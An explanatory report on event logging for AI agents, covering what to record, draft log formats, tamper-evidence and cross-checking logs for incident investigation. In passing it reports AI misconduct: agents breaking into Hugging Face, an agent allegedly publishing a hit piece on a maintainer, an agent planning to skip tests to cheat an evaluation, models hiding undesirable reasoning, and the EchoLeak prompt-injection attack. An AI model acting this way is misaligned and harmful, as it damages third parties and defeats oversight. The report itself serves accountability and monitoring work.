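# Logging AI agents' actions and sharing incidents between deployments

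## Agents, logs and accountability

An AI agent is an AI model that can use tools, such as a command line, an email account or a payment service, and that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. People use agents to write software, research reports and make purchases. An agent's mistakes can do harm outside the conversation. For example, it can delete a file, send a confidential record to the wrong person or make an unintended purchase. An organisation that runs agents can therefore keep an event log, a time-ordered record of the agent's inputs and outputs, the tools it used and what those tools returned. After an incident, an event in which an agent's use led to harm, the log helps people work out what went wrong and who should answer for it. The organisation can also share what it learned so that others recognise the same problem sooner.

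An agent may have a developer, which builds the model, and a separate operator, which runs the agent (EU law calls them provider and deployer). Microsoft, for instance, runs OpenAI's models inside its own products. In such cases, each company may hold part of the record of the agent's actions.

### One task, step by step

The model inside an agent only produces text. Ordinary software around it, called the scaffold, turns some of that text into actions, such as opening a file or sending an email. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) explains how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In the example, a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to README.md, the introductory file of a software project.

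1. The scaffold assembles a prompt. It combines standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note on permissions (which folders the agent may write to, and when it must ask the user first), the current folder and the user's request. A saved copy preserves the agent's instructions and permissions as they stood at the start.

2. The scaffold sends the prompt to the model on OpenAI's servers, and the server adds a system message of its own. Only the server's side has the complete input at this point. A log on the user's machine may lack that message.

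3. The model replies with a tool call, which is a request to act outside the model. Here it asks the scaffold to run a command that prints README.md. Some reasoning comes with the request, in the form of a readable summary and an encrypted block that the server can decrypt. The log can capture the exact command, the summary and an identifying number for the call.

4. The scaffold runs the command and adds the output to the prompt under the same number. Request and result need separate entries, since a command can fail. If the tool belongs to another company, that company can keep its own record of the call.

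5. The scaffold sends the longer prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats, sometimes for hundreds of tool calls, until the model writes a message to the user in place of another request. In the example the message reports that the diagram is in place. The log should hold that message and also the changed file, because the message is only the model's account of the work.

This sequence is one run, and the record of it is a transcript. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter one. An operator that saved only the latest prompt would lose the earlier steps, so the scaffold has to write the log as the run proceeds.

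### Logs, monitors and telemetry

The proposal to use such records to govern agents took shape in 2024, when *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues) set out three measures. Agent identifiers would show other parties that they are dealing with an agent, and possibly which one. Real-time monitoring would flag or stop bad behaviour as it occurs. Activity logs, another name for event logs, would let people trace causes afterwards. Agents are better suited to logging than people in one respect, because developers can design them to record their own activity automatically and in detail (*Governing AI Agents*, 2025).

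Monitoring and logging are easy to confuse because both use the same stream of events. Chan and colleagues compare them to two features of a messaging service, where a moderation filter can delete an abusive message immediately even if no one keeps the chat history. A monitor, which is a program or model that reads events and flags suspicious ones, likewise needs no stored log, and some cloud companies already offered language models with live abuse checks but no logging. However, a live monitor catches only what it can recognise at that moment, while a log lets someone recognise the problem months later if they read it. OpenAI did not learn that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models and datasets, until a week after the event, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

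Engineers collect performance telemetry, such as figures on speed, cost and errors, to keep a service healthy, and many dashboards also trace prompts and tool names. In the README task, telemetry might show a few quick tool calls and no errors even if the agent had overwritten the wrong file. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) argues that such tools are not enough for an audit. A dashboard may leave out who requested an action, who approved it, or what kind of data it touched, and those are the details in dispute after an incident.

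### What a log can settle

Nian and colleagues give the example of a company's agent that reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. A day later, the recipient complains that the email contained confidential details. Holding anyone accountable requires finding out what happened, which agent did it, on whose authority, why, who could have prevented it and who owes a remedy. The log helps a great deal in answering the first of these questions, but much less in answering the last.

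An investigator can establish what happened from the log alone if the log is complete and nobody has altered it. Suppose an agent queries a customer database and then sends an email. If the log shows that the agent made a query but omits the query itself and the data returned, the investigator cannot tell whose records the agent saw. A complete log also records every step in order. For example, a policy check might block the first version of the email, and the agent might then reword it and get a person's approval for the second. If the log holds only the query and the final send, nobody can distinguish ordinary work from a retry that got around the rule. To trace effects beyond the agent's reach, such as where the recipient forwarded the email, the investigator needs other people's records.

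An organisation can easily find out which of its own agents acted if it labels them finely enough. Operators may run many copies of the same agent, and agents hand work to one another. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore recommends a persistent identifier for each copy, since the model's name would not distinguish identical copies. Outsiders have more difficulty, and in two incidents the victims could see what an agent had done but needed an admission to connect it to an owner. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events from the intrusion and still could not say which model had produced them, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI (2026) supplied the answer five days later. In a smaller incident, Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the Python library matplotlib, rejected code from an agent called MJ Rathbun and then became the subject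 of a hostile article, allegedly written by the agent. When The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* appeared, the agent was still active and nobody had claimed responsibility. Its operator came forward only later, according to a follow-up listed in the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

A log can only partly establish whether an agent's action was authorised. It can contain the user's instruction, the agent's permissions and any approval, but whether the person who clicked "approve" had the right to do so depends on company policy or a contract. Nian and colleagues make this point formally for simple rules such as "this tool requires the user's prior approval". Checking a log against such a rule can find that the agent complied, that it violated the rule, or that the matter is undecidable. If the log format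 omits a field that the rule depends on, the result is undecidable no matter how many other events the log holds. Their method does not cover rules that call for judgement, such as a ban on disclosing anything that could identify a customer.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) predicts that a court applying Indian law would treat a government department's agent as the department's instrument, because the department configured it, gave it credentials and presented it to citizens as acting on its behalf. Technical records can prove the configuration and the credentials, but evidence of how the department presented the agent would have to come from notices, web pages and witnesses.

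The reason for an action is harder to recover, even when the transcript seems to state it. Many models write out their reasoning before acting, in a chain of thought. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) consider this useful evidence with a serious weakness, because the written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action. They also cite an experiment in which penalising models for reasoning about cheating led them to hide undesirable behaviour. As the README task showed, a Codex user gets a readable summary but cannot read the encrypted part.

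Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of incidents into system factors (training, standing instructions, the scaffold), contextual factors (the task, the tools and the information the agent meets) and cognitive errors, such as overlooking or misreading an input. If someone planted hidden instructions in a web page that the email agent read, the log could show the planted text and the point at which the agent began to follow it. To learn why the scaffold failed to filter it out, an investigator would need design documents and a history of recent changes, and perhaps a chance to rerun the same version of the model. Sometimes even the developer does not know why a system misbehaved. When an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025, OpenAI could only hypothesize that several changes that looked beneficial separately had combined badly.

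A log can show who had a chance to act, but it cannot fully establish whether they could have prevented the harm, because it records only what happened. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious agent activity on 27 June, before the breach, and that on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. Judging that decision fairly requires the staff's testimony and the rules they worked under.

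Responsibility also depends on who could see what the agent was doing. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that if a developer's design stops the user from observing an agent's helpers, the user's failure to step in cannot relieve the developer of responsibility. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests assigning accountability in advance to roles such as system owner or approval authority. An investigator then has to check whether a known person did their assigned job, which is far easier than finding the one decisive actor in a chain of people and agents.

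An agent cannot owe anyone a legal duty, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes, so any duty has to fall on a person or an organisation. In the UK, a claimant suing for negligence must show a duty of care, a breach of it, harm and loss, and *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) identifies foreseeability as the obstacle. A user who tells an agent to send an email can foresee that it will write and send one, but it is much harder to foresee what an agent will do with a broad goal and a dozen tools. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes two legal claims that could be brought against developers: product liability for a defective design, and unjust enrichment, under which a court could make a company give up profits it gained unjustly at others' expense. It also notes that the law has no established doctrine for failures of autonomous agents. A good log shows a court what the agent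 did, whichever of these theories the claim relies on.

### Who wants the record

Users want to check what an agent did in their name, but they also have reason to fear the record. Chan and colleagues warn that when an agent handles someone's shopping, correspondence and finances, information about the agent may amount to information about the person. Business customers similarly worry that the record could reveal trade secrets.

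Operators need logs to repair faults and to defend themselves, but the same entries can prove that the operator controlled the agent, which helps make the operator liable. Users' and operators' interests can also conflict over the agent's instructions. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes a hypothetical shopping agent whose hidden instructions favour certain sellers even when a lower price is available. The user receives an acceptable product and may never suspect anything. Only a record that includes the hidden instructions would reveal the conflict, and the operator has a strong incentive to keep them private.

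Developers hold the documentation and the model, but Ezell and colleagues observe that developers have little incentive to share some of what they find. An outsider such as Shambaugh, who has no contract with either company, therefore depends on the companies' goodwill or on an investigator with the power to request information. Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies store complete inputs and outputs by default, include a redacted version in the incident report and give investigators the rest on request.

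A regulator also wants to compare many operators. The danger of surveillance is greatest here, because a few large operators can see the activity of many people. Chan and colleagues would limit the detail and number of records that any party receives to the minimum its legitimate purpose requires. They cite a precedent in finance, where the US commodities regulator collects identifying information on traders whose transactions exceed a set threshold.

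### From proposal to principle

Chan and colleagues did not call for immediate adoption and asked for more study of the drawbacks. Two years later the idea had much wider backing. A companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, made auditability one of ten principles for managing agents. Under this principle, authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during a run and after it. Agent developers build the logging, and operators configure and protect it. Where several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them must keep the audit trail coherent. The principle has no legal force, and the companion report describes its findings as exploratory.

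The case for logging agents' actions and sharing incidents rests on two claims. The first is that complete logs support accountability. Nian and colleagues put this strongly, writing that "no agent system can be accountable without auditability". They claim that a good record is necessary for accountability, but not that it is sufficient. By accountability they mean determining compliance and assigning responsibility, not providing remedies. They have not yet carried out a full audit of a deployed system, from its logs to a verdict.

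The other claim is that incidents from one deployment can improve detection in others. A deployment is one setting in which an agent runs, with its own tools, permissions, users and logs. Chan and colleagues suggested that analysts could find new kinds of behaviour in logs and use them to improve monitoring. It is less certain that such lessons would apply to a different operator. An action that signalled an attack in one company may be routine in another, so a monitor trained to flag it at the first could raise many false alarms at the second.

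## Choosing what to record

An operator has to decide what to log about its agents before it knows which incident the logs will have to explain. To guide that choice, Ezell and colleagues provide a detailed table that lists 18 kinds of information and marks which causes of an incident each could reveal. The causes are the system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors introduced above. The table below condenses their entries into the records an operator would keep, and adds the accountability questions that each record helps to answer.

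| Record | Causes it can reveal | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | System | Why did the agent act as it did? |
| User prompt | Contextual | On whose authority did it act? |
| Outside content the agent read | Contextual | Why did it act as it did? |
| Chain of thought | All | Why did it act as it did? |
| Tool calls, results and errors | All for the calls; contextual for results and errors | What happened? |
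| Approvals and refusals | Not listed | On whose authority? Who could have prevented it? |
| Memory | Contextual | Why did it act as it did? |
| Model and software versions | All | Which agent was it? Who could have prevented it? |
| State of the tool before and after | Contextual | What happened? |

### From the prompt to the tool

The system prompt contains an agent's standing instructions. A company can change it without changing the model, so the log should include the exact text or a version number that identifies it. In May 2025, a change to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, caused it to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Someone who saw only those conversations could easily have blamed the model's training. The user's prompt shows what the person asked for, and therefore what the agent was authorized to do.

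The log should hold the text of any outside content the agent reads during a run, such as web pages, emails and documents, as the agent received it, because a web page can change the next day. EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let an attacker make Copilot reveal private data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Public advisories described the attack, but Ezell and colleagues could not tell from them why Copilot complied. To find out, they would want the email itself, the intermediate prompts, the agent's outputs and any reasoning.

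The chain of thought is valuable when it contains a false assumption or a plan. In 2025 research cited by Ezell and colleagues, an OpenAI agent wrote out a plan to cheat an evaluation by skipping the tests meant to check its code. Few other records could show intent so directly. However, as the previous section explained, written reasoning can be inaccurate, and models can learn to hide it.

Because of these weaknesses, a chain of thought is better evidence of misconduct than of good conduct. An investigator has good reason to believe a written plan to cheat if the next tool call carries it out, but a chain of thought with nothing suspicious in it is only weak evidence that the model behaved well, since a model can act on something it never wrote down. An investigator should therefore check each stated reason against the other records. For example, if an agent's reasoning refers to a customer's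 request for a full refund, the investigator can check whether the customer's message contains that request.

Some tools fill in reasoning that was never in the log. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe one, Watson, in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, a survey of 90 studies. Watson uses a language model to construct likely reasoning from an agent's inputs and outputs. They point out that this reasoning is inferred and did not come from the agent. An operator that keeps it should label it clearly, because an investigator could otherwise mistake another model's guess for the agent's own words.

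The log needs each tool call's exact parameters, its result and any error. Ezell and colleagues describe a support agent that usually looks up a customer's order history but gives generic advice when the order system limits its requests. Without the error message, the advice looks like carelessness. The scaffold can also cut or reformat a result before passing it to the model. For example, a coding agent may fail to fix a bug because the scaffold passes on only some of the error messages. To detect this, an operator has to log both what the tool returned and what the model received.

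Ezell and colleagues' table is about causes and understandably has no separate entry for approvals and refusals, but these are needed to establish what an agent was authorized to do. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) fill this gap in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* by proposing a record for each change in permission during a run, such as an initial grant, a later approval, a narrowing, a withdrawal or an expiry. Reading these records in order shows what the agent was allowed to do at any given moment.

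The logging format in *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) requires the software to record a refusal before the refused action could have run. A record written afterwards may be accurate, but it cannot show that the check was in place in time to stop the action.

Some agents keep notes from one run to the next. The log should include the notes that the agent read and identify the run that wrote each one. If an agent saves a mistaken instruction in March and follows it in June, the June transcript will contain the note but not where it came from. The closest entry in Ezell and colleagues' table is narrower, covering data that a tool stores about a user for personalisation.

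Version records cover the model, the scaffold and the tools, as well as settings such as temperature, which controls how much a model's output varies. Rerunning an incident is informative only if all of these match the original run. A change log can also show that a problem began with a particular update and help identify who made it.

A record of the tool's state shows what an action did without relying on the agent's account. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a shopping cart, whose contents an operator would save before, during and after the agent's visit. The tool's state is often the hardest thing to record, because the tool may belong to another company or run on the user's computer. They suggest that developers ask users to share such details voluntarily, as many software packages already do after a crash.

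### Which agent, and for whom

A record of an action is of little use for accountability unless it can be tied to an agent and a person. Sharif's format gives each agent instance a permanent identifier that survives restarts, so that identical copies can be told apart, and gives each session a new one. An operator needs both because one instance may handle thousands of sessions.

The person who started the task is easier to overlook. Sharif's format has no field for that person, though it can name a human who overrode the agent. Kühlewind and Birkholz's sample record of an action has an "on behalf of" entry that identifies the user the agent was serving.

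Agents also pass work to other agents, known as sub-agents, which may pass it on again. Kühlewind and Birkholz would attach a delegation chain to each action, a list that starts with the user and grows at every handover. Nobody may remove or reorder the earlier names. In their example, a user asks for a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. Without a record that links the request to each handover, the user cannot tell which of the three companies' agents was at fault, or whom to ask for a refund.

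The chain reveals to every company along the route who took part earlier, so Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest replacing it with an opaque identifier where the work crosses from one organisation to another.

Shared credentials make it harder to trace an action to a particular agent. Suppose a company runs 40 agents that all use the same key to log in to a payment service. The service's records will attribute every payment to that key. The company may have its own log of which agent did what, but the service's records can't confirm it. If someone steals the key, the thief's payments will look like the agents'. According to the industry site NHIMG, when a record reduces the whole chain of delegation to one shared account, the organisation loses the evidence of why an action was allowed.

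If agents share a signing key, a valid digital signature shows only that someone with the key produced the record. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore require an agent that signs its own records to use a key tied to its own credential, "never with a long-lived shared key". They also want each tool or outside service to record the request as it arrived, so investigators don't have to rely on the agent's version. An operator can already issue separate credentials inside its own company. Doing this between companies is harder, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists agent identity standards among the infrastructure still missing.

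### A wrong refund in six records

Consider an invented example. An online shop runs a support agent that hands refunds to a sub-agent. A customer reports a broken kettle, and the shop refunds the entire order, including a coffee machine that works perfectly well. The log of the run contains these records:

```
1  10:00:02  REQUEST      by customer-311
   text: "The kettle in order 7731 arrived broken. Please refund it."

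2  10:00:09  DELEGATION   by support-agent-04     follows 1
   to: refund-agent-17    task: "Refund order 7731"
   permission: up to £50; more needs an employee's approval

3  10:00:12  TOOL RESULT  for refund-agent-17     follows 2
   tool: read-order       result: kettle £24, coffee machine £240

4  10:03:40  APPROVAL     by employee-62          follows 3
   shown: "Refund £264 for order 7731?"    answer: yes

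5  10:03:41  TOOL CALL    by refund-agent-17      follows 4
   tool: pay-refund       order: 7731      amount: £264

6  10:03:43  TOOL RESULT  from payment-service    follows 5
   credential: refund-agent-17
   refunded before: £0    refunded after: £264
```

The mistake is in record 2, where the support agent left out the kettle. The refund agent then carried out the task as worded. The employee could have stopped the payment but saw only a total and an order number, not the customer's message.

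An investigator can work this out in a few minutes because the log is so complete. Removing any single field would leave part of the explanation missing.

| Field removed | Question that nobody can then answer from the log |
|---|---|
| Text in record 1 | Did the customer want a refund for the kettle or for everything? |
| Task in record 2 | Did the support agent pass on the wrong request, or did the refund agent misread a correct one? |
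| Permission in record 2 | Did this refund need an employee's approval? |
| Result in record 3 | Did the refund agent have the price of the kettle? |
| Name in record 4 | Who approved the refund, and did they have the right to? |
| Text shown in record 4 | Could the employee have noticed the mistake? |
| Amount in record 5 | Did the agent request £264, or did the payment service pay the wrong sum? |
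| Earlier balance in record 6 | Did this call pay out the money, or had a previous one already done so? |

The credential in record 6 lets the payment company confirm that refund-agent-17 requested the payment. The shop's own log already records this, but in a dispute the customer may have no reason to trust the shop's records. Whether the customer has to return the £240 depends on the law and the shop's terms of sale, so even the full log does not settle it.

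### The available formats

A common format would let an investigator combine logs from several companies without translating each one first. Several candidates exist, all still drafts when last listed in 2026. One comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common names for the fields in performance telemetry. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers the agent's steps, and its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers calls to the model. Sharif's format and Kühlewind and Birkholz's architecture are both drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet.

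The remaining two apply to AI systems in general. They are the international standard ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), and its European counterpart, CEN-CENELEC's prEN 18229-1, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

| Format | Latest status | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry | In development | A model call's record should be named after the operation and the model. The name of a tool record must include the tool. |
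| Sharif | Individual draft of 19 August 2026; expires 19 February 2027 | Twelve fields: record identifier, time, agent, agent version, session, type of action, details, outcome, trust level, previous record, hash of the previous record, and whether the record came before, during or after the action. |
| Kühlewind and Birkholz | Individual draft of 7 September 2026; expires 11 March 2027 | No fixed fields yet. It proposes four types of record: interactions, actions, delegations and changes in authorisation. |
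| ISO/IEC 24970 | Final draft | A common information model for logged events, for use with a risk management system. |
| CEN-CENELEC prEN 18229-1 | Draft of May 2026, out for comment | Events grouped by purpose, including the analysis of hazards, possible substantial modifications, monitoring after release and support for operators. |

OpenTelemetry's conventions are the most practical starting point because engineers can build on telemetry they already collect, but the conventions change often. According to Greptime (2026), every release from version 1.37 to 1.41 changed the part that covers generative AI. Version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider, so a search across older and newer logs has to use both names. OpenTelemetry says existing software that follows version 1.36 or earlier should not switch by default. Two agents in one company may therefore produce different fields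 for the same event, so it is worth storing the version number with every record. The conventions have since moved to their own repository, where they remain in development. TrueFoundry, a vendor, recommends keeping that in mind when adopting them.

The two internet drafts carry much less authority than they appear to. Anyone can submit such a draft, and both are the work of individuals, without the IETF's endorsement. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) proposed a session on the subject, the kind of meeting that can lead to a working group, but the request was marked as declined on 6 July 2026. Kühlewind and Birkholz published a new version of their draft two months later. Sharif's draft also maps its fields to ISO/IEC 24970 as though that were a standard on the life cycle of AI systems, when its subject is logging, so the mapping is not a reliable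 way for an operator to show compliance.

The ISO/IEC and European standards are closer to completion than the internet drafts and have more authority. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard supplies the technical content and the European one connects it to EU law. In June 2026, the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one was open for comment. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still lists the international standard as a final draft. Neither standard is specific to agents, so they probably won't cover delegation in as much detail as the internet drafts do.

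The three formats that cover agents would each leave out a different part of the refund incident.

Sharif's format would record the customer's message, the task and the amount only as hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text, and the text cannot be recovered from it. (The draft also uses hashes to link records, so that later changes are detectable.) The operator has to keep any original text separately. Otherwise, an investigator who already had the wording of the task could confirm that it was genuine, but could not get it from the log. For systems that EU law classes as high-risk, the format has the advantage of recording the decision to allow a payment separately from its result, because it requires a record before every movement of money and expects another afterwards.

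Kühlewind and Birkholz's sample delegation record would show that the support agent passed on its permission to make refunds, and when that permission expired. It would not include the wording of the task, which contained the mistake. Their draft does allow an operator to log messages between agents as interactions, so the investigation would depend on whether the shop had logged them.

OpenTelemetry's conventions have a field for the parameters of a tool call, which could hold the £264. They also have fields for the agent software's name, identifier and version. But according to a TinyFish newsletter, they don't cover who authorised the agent to act or under what constraints. The shop would have to add its own fields for the employee's approval and the £50 limit.

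An operator choosing a format now would probably do best to use OpenTelemetry's names where they exist and add fields for the user, the delegation chain, permissions and the messages between agents. Converting well-labelled records to a finished standard later should be manageable, but the operator cannot go back and add information it never recorded.

### How much space a log needs

The volume of text is smaller than one might expect. Take an operator whose agents complete 10,000 runs a day, with 200 events in each run and 5 KB per event, which is roughly 800 words of English:

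10,000 runs × 200 events × 5 KB = 10 GB a day

10 GB × 183 days ≈ 1.8 TB in six months

That much data would fit on a single ordinary hard drive, although a careful operator would keep several copies. At this scale, the cost of storage is a poor reason to leave fields out, and privacy is a better one.

The figure depends heavily on what counts as an event. As the README example showed, the scaffold sends the model a longer prompt on every cycle. If each of the 200 records held the whole conversation so far, rather than only the 5 KB that was new, one run would take up 5 KB × (1 + 2 + … + 200), or about 100 MB instead of 1 MB. The operator's log would then grow by a terabyte a day. The operator can avoid this by storing each piece of text once and having later records refer to it. If the scaffold replaces a long conversation with a shorter version, the log should include that version too,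 because the model reads it next.

Large items such as screenshots need separate storage. Sharif recommends a maximum of 64 KB per record, and software that checks the format must reject any record above 256 KB.

Finding the right record can be harder than storing it. OpenTelemetry's earlier design created a separate event for each message. Greptime reports that long conversations produced many small events that were hard to search and connect. Our imaginary operator produces two million events a day, so an investigator who cannot filter them by run, agent and user may never find the six they need.

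### What "complete" can mean

Operators often describe their logs as complete, but the word means little without a list of what should be there. Wang and colleagues supply one in the form of ten yes-or-no measures for comparing logging methods. Eight of them concern coverage:

- **Where the method records:** the run as a whole, individual calls to models and tools, and communication between agents or other components.
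- **What it records:** the context of each agent, inputs and results, timing and cost, reasoning, and permissions.

Under these strict definitions, a method gets credit for inputs and results only if it keeps more than identifiers, times and whether each step succeeded. Sharif's hashes would therefore not be enough without the separate store of original text. To get credit for permissions, a method must record the permission that determined whether the action was allowed, not just the agent's identity. The log of the wrong refund does fairly well on these measures, but it would fail on reasoning because it doesn't record why the support agent left out the kettle.

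When Wang and colleagues applied the measures to published logging methods, they found that most capture individual model and tool calls well. Reasoning, permissions and communication between agents appear less consistently. These are largely the records an investigator needs to decide who was responsible, so even a detailed log may not settle that question.

The last two measures concern how a method collects its records. Most methods run inside the agent's software, where they have access to prompts and context but can miss what happens elsewhere. Others collect records from outside it. AgentSight, for example, records an agent's traffic with the model and its effects on the operating system. If an agent runs a harmless-looking script that deletes a folder, the internal log may contain only the script's name, while the external log could show the deletion but not the task behind it. Using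 both would give a more complete record, but Wang and colleagues found only a few methods that combine them.

A yes on one of these measures means that a method can record permissions, for instance, but not that it did so for every action. An operator therefore also needs to check individual runs to confirm that every tool call has a result or an error and that every sub-agent's work can be traced back to a request. Sharif's format requires an explicit entry for any gap that a crash leaves in the log, so an investigator can at least see that something is missing. Under the same format, agents working in parallel should keep separate sessions, and the parent's delegation record should refer to each one, but there is no field for that reference. An operator would have to add one to trace the sub-agents' work back to a request.

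Even the most thorough log will omit some facts. A prompt contains what the user typed, which may differ from what the user meant. An approval shows that an employee clicked "yes" but not whether they read the question. Ezell and colleagues mention a browsing agent whose screenshots would not reveal that someone had accepted a website's data policy in an earlier session. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their architecture cannot help if an outside service refuses to record what happened, or if all the record-keepers collude.

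Omissions are also easy to miss. If the refund agent had paid out the £264 without asking an employee, the log would contain no approval or refusal. It would be shorter and look cleaner, and only someone who knew about the £50 limit would realise that a record was missing.

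## Keeping the record trustworthy

A log can mislead an investigator if an entry is missing or was wrong from the start, for instance because the scaffold recorded £24 after paying £264. Someone can also change or delete a correct entry later. These failures need different safeguards, and software sold as "tamper-proof logging" may protect only against later changes and deletions.

| Failure | Example | Main safeguard | What remains uncertain |
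|---|---|---|---|
| Never recorded | The agent pays £264 and no entry exists | Save an entry before allowing the action; compare the log with a second source | Actions that bypass every recorded route |
| Recorded falsely at the source | The entry shows £24 from the start | Compare the log with a source that neither the agent nor its scaffold writes | Errors that both sources share |
| Altered later | Someone changes £264 to £24 a week afterwards | A hash chain, with its latest value stored elsewhere | The original figure, unless a copy survives |
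| Deleted | Someone removes the entry | Copies under separate control; a hash chain to reveal the gap | Entries that nobody had copied yet |

### Who should write the log

An agent with command-line access may be able to edit any file its account can reach, possibly including its own log. A component that the agent cannot change should therefore write the log. Sharif's format recommends this for any agent whose identity an outside authority has vouched for. This component can be a gateway that the agent's requests pass through or a separate monitoring process, and it should sign its records with its own key. Other agents may log their own actions, but the first record of the session should state this.

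The scaffold usually writes the log, and often nobody keeps a second one to compare it with. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to examine the source code of 16 agent frameworks. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

A scaffold can leave things out of its records without falsifying anything. SWE-agent, a widely used scaffold for coding agents, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent three in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply, asked for a single call, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found that it had rejected replies, for this or one other reason, in 19 of 28 runs with one model. The saved records were accurate, but nothing in them showed that anything was missing.

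A crash can have the same effect if it comes after a payment but before the log entry. *Janus* (Arslan, 2026) describes a system that holds each payment until the decision to allow it is safely in the log. After a crash, the log may contain a decision with no result, but an investigator can ask the payment company what happened. Over 72 hours, Arslan killed the logging program 81,033 times and found no damage to the log's integrity. The protection is strongest when Janus sits between the agent and the tool. In its other mode, the agent's own software carries out the action and could proceed even if Janus refuses it.

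Wherever the log is written, the operator should copy each entry off the agent's machine immediately. If an attacker takes over that machine, nobody can trust the entries written afterwards, a limitation that *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) acknowledges in its own system. Earlier entries are safe only if a copy is already on another machine. An operator that copies its log every night could lose a day of evidence, while one that sends each entry immediately would lose very little. The receiving storage should let the agent's machine add entries but not change or remove them, and its administrator password should be held by someone who doesn't administer the agent's machine.

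### Comparing the log with a second source

Other systems often record an agent's actions too. A payment company lists refunds, a cloud provider logs commands, and a mail gateway logs deliveries. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows how much these records can add, using an invented case in which a firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. Zhao narrows the claim to emails with attachments sent in March and checks them against the logs of the agent, the server that issues permissions, and the gateway that all external mail must pass through.

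One email appears in all three logs with the same recipient and attachment, so it complied with the firm's policy. For another, the agent's log records that a user confirmed it in the chat window, but the permission server's complete log shows that the server never issued a permission. That email broke the policy, and one violation is enough to refute the firm's claim.

The agent's log passes every integrity check, but it lists only three of the four emails the gateway delivered. Zhao leaves the fourth email unexplained because the gateway identifies only a shared account. The agent may have sent the email without logging it, the log may have lost the entry, or an employee may have used the account. Separate credentials would have shown whether the agent or an employee sent it.

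Zhao also proves that an operator's own records can never establish such a claim. Suppose the log shows three emails, all approved. If the agent had sent a fourth without approval and the operator had left it out, the log would be exactly the same, so an auditor who reads only that log cannot conclude that every email was approved. The proof assumes that the operator can omit actions from its log, which is realistic for most agents today.

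Dai and colleagues tested a second source on real coding agents. They placed one recorder between the scaffold and the model. Another, on the computer where the agent worked, logged each program started and each file changed. They compared these logs with the scaffold's own record and treated anything only in the outside logs as an omission, and anything only in the scaffold's record as a fabrication or a rewrite. In a test on 84 runs, with the rules fixed beforehand, the comparison caught 64 of 66 deliberate alterations. It raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records, though it found calls that SWE-agent had dropped from its record.

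Careful reading did not reliably detect alterations. In another set of records, the best AI reader flagged 49% of the altered copies, and panels of three people flagged 37% by majority vote.

Both recorders were necessary. In one experiment, a modified scaffold changed a failed test result to a pass before it reached the model or the record, so the recorder beside the model logged the false result. The other recorder had logged the test program's exit code, which indicates success or failure, and this exposed the change in all 11 cases. The experiment used coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so the results may not carry over to an agent that works for days or acts mainly through other companies' services.

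For those services, the recipient is the natural second source. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that each service sign a receipt for every request it gets from an agent, encrypt the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publish it in a public log. Neither the agent nor its operator could forge a receipt. But services have little reason to issue receipts now, as Figuera admits, and a service that colludes with the operator could issue false ones. For now, an operator will mostly have to rely on the statements and delivery logs that services already produce.

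### Hash chains

A hash chain makes a log tamper-evident, which means that it does not prevent changes but does make them detectable. Each event's hash also depends on the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1) || e(i))

Here e(i) is event number i, H is the hash function, and || joins two items end to end. A toy version of H shows how the chain works. The chain starts at 0. For each refund, the toy H multiplies the previous value by 7, adds the amount in pounds, and keeps the last three digits.

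| Event | Refund | Original value | Value if event 3 becomes £24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £24 | 024 | 024 |
| 2 | £50 | 218 | 218 |
| 3 | £264 | 790 | **550** |
| 4 | £12 | 542 | **862** |
| 5 | £8 | 802 | **042** |

Changing event 3 changes every value after it. If someone edits the amount but leaves the stored values alone, anyone who recomputes the chain will get 550 where the log has 790. Removing event 3 also breaks the chain, because event 4 would then give 538 instead of 542.

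The toy function is too weak for real use because a refund of £1,264 would also give 790. A real hash function such as SHA-256 produces 32 bytes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different events with the same hash.

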